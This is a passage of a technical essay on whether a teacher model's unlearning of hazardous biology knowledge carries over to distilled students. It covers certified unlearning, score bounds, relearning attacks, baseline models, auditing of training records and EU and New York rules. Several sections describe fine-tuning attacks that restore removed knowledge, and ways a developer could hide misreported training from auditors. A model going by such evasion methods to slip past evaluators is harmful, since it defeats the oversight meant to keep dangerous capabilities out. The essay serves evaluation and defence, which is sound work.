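A reused random seed is harder to notice. The proof requires the student's random choices to be independent of the teacher's, and a student that starts from the reference model's original random weights breaks this condition. Some guarantees hold even then. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) assume an attacker who knows the reference model's initial weights and the order of its training data. They report that two certified methods, model clipping and rewind-to-delete, keep their guarantees against this attacker. A student of such a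 teacher could therefore reuse the initial weights, as long as the unlearning step drew fresh noise.

Repeated deletions weaken the guarantee. If a developer unlearns and distils again after each round of deletion requests, an attacker can compare the released students. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore applies the guarantee to the whole sequence of released models. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε and δ add up across releases. After ten releases at the values above, a 2% probability could become about 5.4%.

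### Models that have such guarantees

Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear classifiers. Their method estimates how removing a record would change the best weights, applies that change, and relies on noise added during training to hide the remaining error. They extended it to deep networks only by applying it to a final linear layer, and the layers below had to be trained on public data or with differential privacy. This would not help much with a language model, which picks up most of its knowledge in those lower layers.

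Researchers have since found a few methods for whole neural networks. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues count 11 papers with guarantees for non-convex models, which include deep networks. They count 14 for convex models, such as linear classifiers, and 98 on approximate methods with no guarantee. Some of the non-convex guarantees depend on mathematical assumptions that modern networks may violate.

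Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained and unlearned a model, then tried to guess from the result which batches of data the developer had deleted. The accuracy of the guesses sets a minimum for the true ε. One method's guarantee assumes a convex model. When that assumption failed, on a small image classifier, the method's ε was at least 142.5, which makes the guarantee worthless. Model clipping and rewind-to-delete passed the audit, but passing doesn't confirm a guarantee. Model clipping's measured minimum stayed near zero even when its guaranteed ε was 100,000, which is so high that it guarantees almost nothing.

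Certified unlearning is mostly infeasible for large language models. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* notes that existing guarantees do not apply to language models when training can change all the weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that certified methods usually need more than the forget set's gradients, or place conditions on the original training run. Most practical methods for language models meet neither requirement. According to *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026), any proof must also depend on the algorithm that trained the model, so an evaluator who receives only the finished weights cannot certify them this way.

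Compute is another obstacle. Some guarantees have to hold for any starting weights, including random ones. If an unlearning method with such a guarantee could turn random weights into a good model faster than retraining, it would itself be a faster way to retrain. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses this argument to show that such guarantees can make it impossible to promise both good performance and less computation than retraining.

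The closest thing to a certified language model is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Guo and colleagues point out that such a model needs no removal step, because it is already nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw a given example. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

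At ε = 2, a 2% probability can rise to about 14.8%. If the material to delete fills two sequences, the standard bound doubles ε to 4. Since e⁴ is about 55, the bound on the 2% event then exceeds 100% and no longer limits it. The model is also much weaker than an ordinary one. It scores 11.2 on TriviaQA, against 39.8 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so it would have far fewer facts to teach a student.

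A weaker certificate might be enough for a fresh student, which learns only from the teacher's labels. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) suggests certifying quantities computed from a model, known as readout functions, as a more manageable goal for complex models. If the certified quantity were the complete set of labels on the transfer data, the proof above would work for a fresh student, but not for one that starts from the teacher's weights.

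### A test score on hazardous questions

Suppose a teacher scores 25% on four-option questions about hazardous biology, which is what guessing would achieve. Its student matches it closely on those questions, with an average KL divergence of 0.02. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far apart their scores can be:

gap ≤ √(KL / 2)

Here the limit is √0.01, or 0.1, so the student scores at most 35%.

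To see why the inequality holds, consider only whether an answer is right. Let p be the teacher's probability of giving the right answer and q the student's. Grouping all the wrong answers together cannot increase the divergence, so the KL divergence is at least

k = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Now subtract 2(p − q)² from k. As q changes, the slope of the result is

(q − p) · [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4]

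Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the part in square brackets is never negative. The result therefore falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and then rises. So k, and therefore the KL divergence, is at least 2(p − q)², which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality. The bound also holds for averages over many questions, because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Solving the formula for k directly gives a limit of about 34.2%, so the simpler bound is only slightly loose here.

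The bound applies to the average probability of the right answer, which is also the expected score when a model samples its answers. Many evaluators instead score the option with the highest probability, and this accuracy can change a lot even when the divergence is tiny. Suppose a teacher always gives the right option 24% and each wrong option about 25.3%, so it gets every question wrong. A student that gives the right option 26% and each wrong option about 24.7% would get every question right, though the KL divergence is only about 0.001. MaxEnt teachers are especially prone to this problem because the method pushes all the options towards equal probability.

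Longer answers loosen the bound because the divergence at each token adds to the total. The table assumes an average divergence of 0.02 per token, measured on the teacher's answers.

| Answer length in tokens | Total KL | Largest possible gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 71 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 100 |

The bound therefore allows a student that matches its teacher well token by token to write out a hazardous procedure that the teacher almost never produces.

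The evaluator must also measure the divergence on prompts about the removed knowledge. Suppose the average is 0.02 over a general mixture in which 1% of the prompts concern hazardous biology. If all of the divergence were on that 1%, the average there would be 2.0, and the bound would allow any score from 0% to 100%. Real students can also diverge from their teachers by more than 0.02. The better of the pruned students in Muralidharan and colleagues' comparison finished at 0.37, which would allow a gap of 43 points if the divergence were the same on hazardous questions.

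An evaluator who has the hazardous questions and their answers can test the student on them, which is more informative than any bound. The divergence is more useful for questions without an answer key, because it limits how much the probability of any possible answer can change.

### Resistance to relearning

Distillation trains a student to match only its teacher's outputs, whereas a relearning attack measures how a model responds when its weights change. Models with identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds, as the silenced and fresh models do in the toy example with a gate, so no bound like Pinsker's can connect output similarity to relearning speed.

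Lee and colleagues' results include every combination of quick and slow relearning:

| Teacher | Student starts from | Teacher relearns | Student relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random weights | Slowly | Slowly |
| Oracle | Reference model | Slowly | Quickly |
| Unlearned model | Random weights | Quickly | More slowly, sometimes close to the oracle |
| Unlearned arithmetic model | Lightly damaged copy of the teacher | Quickly | Almost as quickly |

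A student's test result can therefore differ from its teacher's because of the student's starting weights, which a certificate for the teacher does not cover. A freshly initialized student can pass even if its unlearned teacher fails, and a warm-started student can fail even if its teacher is perfect and passes.

Models with the same score on a skill can also need very different amounts of training to learn it. Marosi and Antal (2026) found this with chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained some models on complete games but never on predicting replies to check, and compared them with models that had learned to answer check and then lost the skill, either through unlearning or because training on it stopped. Even when both kinds initially gave legal replies the same probability, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5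 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it.

Further training can restore a lost skill even when the training data contain no examples of it. Marosi and Antal resumed training on the chess data, still excluding replies to check. Within 12 steps, models unlearned by gradient ascent put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes. For models that had never learned the skill, this share changed by less than 3 percentage points. A warm-started student might likewise regain a suppressed ability during distillation, before anyone attacks it, if the transfer data do not keep the ability suppressed.

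Resistance also depends on how capable the student is in general. Marosi and Antal's models needed less training to learn a withheld skill as they improved on everything else. Among models that scored little better on the skill than models never trained on it, that score correctly predicted which of two models would learn the skill faster only 53% of the time. An estimate based on how well a normally trained model performs at the same stage of training was correct 85% of the time. Two fresh students of the same teacher could therefore differ in resistance because one is more capable overall.

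Zhang and colleagues prove that limits on recovery can carry over from one model to another, but the two must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable in their weights, not just similar in their outputs. A student can therefore inherit resistance to recovery only through a statistical guarantee, in which case it relearns the deleted records about as quickly as a student distilled from the retrained model would.

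### What a developer can carry over

| Claim about the teacher | What the student inherits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a retrained model | The same ε and δ | The deleted records do not return through the transfer data, the starting weights or another model, and the student's random choices are independent or the guarantee allows shared ones |
| Scores at chance on hazardous questions | An expected score within √(KL/2) of the teacher's | The divergence comes from the same kind of question and covers the whole answer |
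| Resists relearning | Nothing from this claim alone | None; an evaluator must attack the student itself |

The developer of a typical language model will have no statistical guarantee of removal to pass on to the student. The teacher's test score is a useful early check, since there is little point in distilling a teacher that still answers hazardous questions. But any claim about what the student knows, or how easily it could relearn, requires testing the student itself.

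### Knowledge that the remaining data can supply

Even a perfect statistical guarantee would not show that a student model lacks knowledge of a subject, because the remaining data may supply that knowledge.

Google researchers Sinha and McKenna (2025) announced their model in a post also titled *VaultGemma*. They explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but acknowledge that it can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

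Repeated text has the same effect. VaultGemma's technical report found no memorised passages in a sample of about a million. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in a public text collection. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma-2-2B. This is consistent with VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee, which treats each copy of a repeated sequence separately.

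Marosi and Antal's chess experiments show that a model can learn much of a skill without any examples of it. They trained models only on games in which no check occurs, then showed them the first check of a new game. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's move highest in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

The models without checks were less reliable than fully trained models at telling legal replies from illegal ones. When the same two moves swapped legality between a pair of positions, they preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% to 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models. They had learned which replies were good but only partly learned that they must escape check.

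A model can also show almost no sign of a skill and still be close to learning it. Marosi and Antal trained a model on text descriptions of molecules but never trained it to predict the digit that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps with those digits included, the probability was 0.36.

A similar effect appeared with the capitals of countries, even though isolated facts might be harder to work out from the remaining data than chess or chemical notation, which follow rules. Marosi and Antal left statements of capitals in the training text of two 7-billion-parameter models but did not train the models to predict them. When they later included these predictions in training, the models' final versions reached the target accuracy with 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from scratch. They also tested one of the models on a shuffled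 list that matched countries with the wrong capitals, and it needed 12 times as many tokens as it did for the real list. The model had apparently learned something about the real capitals from the rest of its training.

These results limit what a statistical guarantee can prove, but they matter less for privacy requests, which require only that the model match a retrained one. For hazardous knowledge, someone still has to measure how much a student distilled from the retrained model knows and how quickly it can learn the rest. If it knows too much or learns too quickly, the developer has to delete more than the obvious examples.

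Deleting related material can help. Marosi and Antal also stopped training some chess models on positions where the king was not yet in check but a careless move would expose it. This reduced the rest of the data's estimated contribution to the skill by 63%, while removing random groups of positions reduced it by 19% or 33%. For hazardous biology, however, the related material would include much ordinary biology that the developer wants the student to know.

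## What evidence a distilled student would need

A teacher's unlearning certificate applies to its student without further testing only if the certificate rests on a statistical guarantee, which developers of large language models rarely have. Otherwise, an evaluator has to decide how much of the teacher's testing to repeat on the student.

### The case for extending the teacher's certificate

Repeating the full evaluation for every student would be slow. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most model evaluations. If a developer made ten students from one teacher, in several sizes and for several uses, testing them one after another would take at least 200 business days. The developer might have replaced some of the models by then.

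The experiments also support extending the teacher's result to a fresh student. In all six of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, the fresh student relearned more slowly than its teacher. If that holds generally, an evaluator who attacks the teacher at length and finds it has little head start in relearning can expect a fresh student to resist at least as well. A smaller student will usually know fewer facts too.

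Incentives matter as well. If every student needed a full evaluation, fewer companies might bother to unlearn a teacher before distilling it.

The argument works best for the narrow group of students that start from new random weights, learn only from the certified teacher, and receive no further training. The removed knowledge could then reach them only through the transfer text or the teacher's outputs, and the evaluator has already examined the teacher.

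### The case for a new certificate

The evaluator examined the teacher's answers, but a student learns from much more than answers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, researchers trained teachers on synthetic documents to make them prefer bears. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the start liked bears about as much as teachers whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the preference to their students. A test of the teachers' preferences would therefore have missed this difference in what they passed on. Nobody has shown this for removed knowledge, but a certificate based on test questions could fail in the same way.

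The evaluator tested the teacher's weights, not the student's, and even rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. Applying the teacher's test results to the student relies on knowing the student's history, which the evaluator usually knows only from the developer. Preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, so training the student from fresh weights does not fully prevent this. The evidence that fresh students resist relearning comes from models with at most 300 million parameters, and no other group appears to have replicated it.

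The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because attacking a student takes far less computing than making one. Take a student with 3 billion parameters that learns from a 70-billion-parameter teacher on 1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token and running a model takes about two:

student: 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10²²

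teacher: 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion = 14 × 10²²

At 400 trillion operations a second, the total comes to about 110,000 processor-hours, most of it spent running the teacher. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a relearning attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The same attack on the 3-billion-parameter student should take about 15 processor-hours. Four such attacks would add roughly 0.05% to the compute needed for distillation.

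Expert time costs more than computing, but the evaluator can reuse the questions, attack data and code prepared for the teacher. A mistake could also be permanent, because nobody can recall copies of a student's weights once a developer publishes them.

It therefore seems better to certify each student separately, though the teacher's results can still reduce the work. If several fresh students are distilled from one teacher by the same recipe, an evaluator could run the longest attack on the most capable student and shorter attacks on the rest, because general ability speeds relearning.

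### Records of how the developer made the student

Before testing anything, an evaluator would want to know where the removed knowledge could have come from.

| Record | What the evaluator would check |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | The seed, the initialisation code and a saved copy, and whether the reference model used the same seed |
| Teacher | Whether its weights are exactly the certified ones, and whether any other model supplied labels |
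| Transfer data | Whether the text covers the removed subject, who selected it, and how the developer made and stored the labels |
| Later training | Every round of fine-tuning, further distillation or compression, with its data and teacher |

The way the developer stores the teacher's labels may affect what the student inherits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens could strengthen the transfer of a preference. Transfer peaked when the researchers kept between 5 and 30 tokens out of about 50,000. Storing labels this way therefore may not remove faint traces of a hidden subject.

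An evaluator also cannot ignore a final round of distillation just because its dataset was small. In the same study, training on a few hundred distinct passages, reused many times, transferred about 90% as much of a preference as training on 20,000 passages did.

### Hazardous questions

The simplest test is to ask the student about the removed subject, but a model can beat random guessing on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, where random guessing would score 25%. They made two harder versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, they used 1,076 questions, hid the list of options, and measured the probability the model gave each answer separately.

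Question format affected the results when researchers tested models trained on data without hazardous biology. The models scored at chance on questions without answer options. When the researchers searched for changes to the models' internal activations that would produce right answers, the attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were removed. They suspect it taught the models tricks for choosing between options. Training on deliberately false biology, which should not teach any true facts, also often raised the models' scores. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions could therefore reject a student that lacked the removed knowledge.

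### A baseline that never saw the material

Interpreting a relearning attack requires a comparison model, because even a model that was never trained on the removed subject eventually learns it under the attack. The most useful public comparison models are the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered data.

They first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, then flagged any training document with at least two of these terms. Their stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. Their milder filter passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, along with a model of the same design on unfiltered data for comparison. Filtering took less than 1% of the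 total compute and caused no visible loss of ability outside biology.

The attack fine-tuned each model on the hazardous papers for two passes, or 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. That is about 38 times as many tokens and 20 times as many steps as Lee and colleagues used against their Korean models. Two runs changed all the weights and two used low-rank training. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then received a protective treatment.

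They also ran an attack that needs no hazardous data, fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not improve on hazardous questions afterward. The comparison models had gone through circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text, and their protection quickly failed. This attack is a good first test for a student, because suppressed knowledge that returns during ordinary training would also return for customers who fine-tune the student with no harmful intent.

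The filtered models still used hazardous information well when the researchers put it in the prompt. Filtering made little difference on 1,000 questions presented with paper abstracts that contained the answers. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt.

A 3-billion-parameter student needs a baseline of its own size, which these models don't provide. Training one on 550 billion tokens would take about 7,000 processor-hours at the speed assumed above, or 6% of the compute needed for one distillation, and evaluators could reuse it for every student of that size.

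The student and the baseline need to match in more than size. A student of a strong teacher may be more capable than a baseline trained on ordinary text, and it would then learn any new subject faster. The strict filter also removed some harmless biology, so a student that kept its ordinary biology would have an advantage that does not come from hazardous knowledge.

An evaluator could partly correct for differences in general ability by also training both models on a control subject that neither knows, such as a set of invented facts. If the student learns the control subject in two-thirds as many steps as the baseline, it should also need about two-thirds as many for hazardous biology. Needing far fewer would suggest that it already had some of the knowledge. This correction assumes that learning speed on one subject predicts learning speed on another, so small differences would be weak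 evidence.

### How far an evaluator can verify the records

An evaluator can easily check a saved set of random weights by running the initialisation code with the stated seed and comparing the result with the developer's copy. It would be better still for the evaluator to choose the seed after the reference model has finished training, so that the two models could not share a seed. Neither step proves that the student's training began from those weights.

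To establish that, the developer would have to save checkpoints and the data used between them. The evaluator could then repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because processors may add numbers in a different order, so the evaluator has to allow a small difference. The first stretch of training matters most because it connects the random weights to the later checkpoints.

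Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so an evaluator would check a sample. If the developer divides the run into 1,000 segments and the evaluator repeats 20 chosen at random, the check takes about 2% of the compute used for distillation.

| Segments that the developer misreported | Chance that the evaluator misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 12% |
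| 200 | 1% |

Sampling would probably catch a developer who misreported a fifth of the transfer data, but would probably miss one who added a small amount of training on the removed subject. In a run of 1 trillion tokens with 1,000 checkpoints, each segment has 1 billion tokens, so the entire 305-million-token attack on the filtered models would fit inside one segment. Testing every checkpoint on hazardous questions would help, since a sudden rise in accuracy would show which segment to inspect. However, a careful cheater could still suppress the knowledge again before the next checkpoint.

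If the developer kept no checkpoints, the evaluator could compare the finished student's weights with those of the teacher and other likely ancestors. If two layers each have 4,096 × 4,096 independent random weights, the correlation between them will usually be within about 0.0005 of zero, so a correlation of 0.01 would be strong evidence of shared ancestry. Trained weights have more structure than random ones, which makes real comparisons noisier. A developer can also hide the relationship by reordering the neurons in each layer without changing the model's outputs. The evaluator would then have to match up the neurons before comparing the weights, and many neurons would be missing from a pruned student.

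Comparing weights cannot identify a fresh student's teacher, because the two never shared any weights. The evaluator would have to look for the teacher's patterns in the student's outputs, such as unusual wording or similar probabilities for unlikely tokens. These might show which family of models the teacher came from. But the evaluator needs to know whether the developer used the unlearned model or the reference model, and a well-made unlearned model behaves almost exactly like the reference model outside the removed subject. A detector that accurately distinguishes one company's models from another's could be close to useless for distinguishing these two.

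Even a fairly accurate detector would produce many false alarms if few students had secretly learned from the reference model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 of 100 students had done so and that the detector misclassifies 10% of each group. It would flag four or five of those students and nine or ten of the others, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A flag could therefore justify a longer relearning attack but not a refusal to certify.

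### How current rules treat distilled models

The EU's code of practice and New York's law on frontier AI both affect how much testing a distilled model receives, but neither certifies that a developer has removed knowledge from a model.

Under the EU code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already passed a full risk assessment, which the code calls a safe reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer must also know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

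A qualifying model does not need independent outside evaluators, and its developer does not have to publish a summary of its risk report. If the older model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the full assessment. If someone broke a teacher's unlearning, every student that relied on it could therefore need a new assessment.

A small student would often pass the benchmark condition because it is weaker than its teacher. But benchmark scores do not measure relearning, and a developer who never attacks the student may not know of any difference in how the two relearn. A cautious evaluator could object on the basis of the code, which lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of risk. Its full assessment also requires developers to test safety measures under pressure, for example with fine-tuning attacks.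 Given Lee and colleagues' results, a developer should foresee that a student built on old weights might relearn quickly.

The teacher may not qualify as a safe reference model. Unless it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, it must have gone through the full assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it. A teacher that a company makes only for distillation and never releases may have met neither requirement.

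The code also leaves out most small models. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act, which presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, interprets the Commission's guidelines to mean that the original model's compute counts in determining whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. It is less clear whether that compute also counts toward the systemic-risk threshold.

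New York has moved away from treating distilled models specially. The original version of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million and its teacher was a frontier model. The teacher's training had to have used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing.

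New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment dropped the rule on distilled models. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how its developer made it.

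That total includes fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A pruned student is arguably a modified version of its parent, so the parent's computing might count towards its total. This is harder to argue for a fresh student, so the law could cover a pruned student of a very large model but exempt a fresh one, although no court has considered the question.

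A developer whose model does count must publish a report when it releases the model. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must include a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it tested only the teacher and then publicly called such a student free of weapons knowledge.

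### Three students of one teacher

A hypothetical company has removed hazardous biology knowledge from a 70-billion-parameter model. The unlearned model scores at chance on hazardous questions and resists a short relearning attack, and an evaluator certifies both results. The company then distills this model into three students with 3 billion parameters each. One starts from random weights, one is a pruned copy of the teacher, and one starts from another developer's model of the same size. All three learn from the teacher's soft labels on the same general text.

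The law might require little of this company. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the EU and New York thresholds. New York's old rule would not have covered the students either, because at $3 per processor-hour, each new distillation of the size calculated earlier would cost about $330,000, far below the rule's $5 million threshold.

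The evaluator compares the students with a filtered baseline of the same size. All the results below are invented. The last two columns show how many fine-tuning steps each model takes to reach 40% on four-option questions.

| Model | Hazardous questions before attack | Steps, hazardous biology | Steps, control subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered baseline | 25% | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Fresh student | 26% | 1,900 | 1,000 |
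| Pruned student | 25% | 150 | 900 |
| Student built on another model | 43% | Already above 40% | 1,000 |

The fresh student learns the control subject in two-thirds as many steps as the baseline, so the evaluator would expect it to reach 40% on hazardous biology in about 2,000 steps. It takes 1,900, which is far fewer than the baseline but too close to the expected figure to show a clear head start. If the records also show that the student had an independent seed and a single teacher, the evaluator could certify it against attacks of the size tested. The certificate would lapse if the company later fine-tuned the student with a different teacher.

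The pruned student gives the same answers as the fresh one before the attack. Judging by the control subject, the attack should need about 1,800 steps on the pruned student, but it needs only 150. The most likely explanation is that pruning kept some of the suppressed knowledge. A real student might do better, because cutting a model from 70 billion parameters to 3 billion removes about 96% of them. From the results in the table, the company could claim that the student does not show the knowledge, but not that the knowledge is gone. To claim removal, the company would have to distil again from random weights, or apply a more robust unlearning method to the student and repeat the attack.

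The student built on another developer's model fails before anyone attacks it. Its hazardous biology came from that model, which the teacher's certificate does not cover. The company could have discovered the problem before distillation by asking the starting model the same questions, which takes very little computing. It could also have looked for a starting model with good evidence that it lacked this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have published the weights of their filtered models, and a student built on one of them would start without most of the hazardous material. At 6.9 billion parameters, those models are more than twice the size this company wants, so it would have to prune one or train a smaller version on the same filtered data. The company would still need to attack the finished student, because the student could have learned some of the hazardous biology from the teacher's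 labels.
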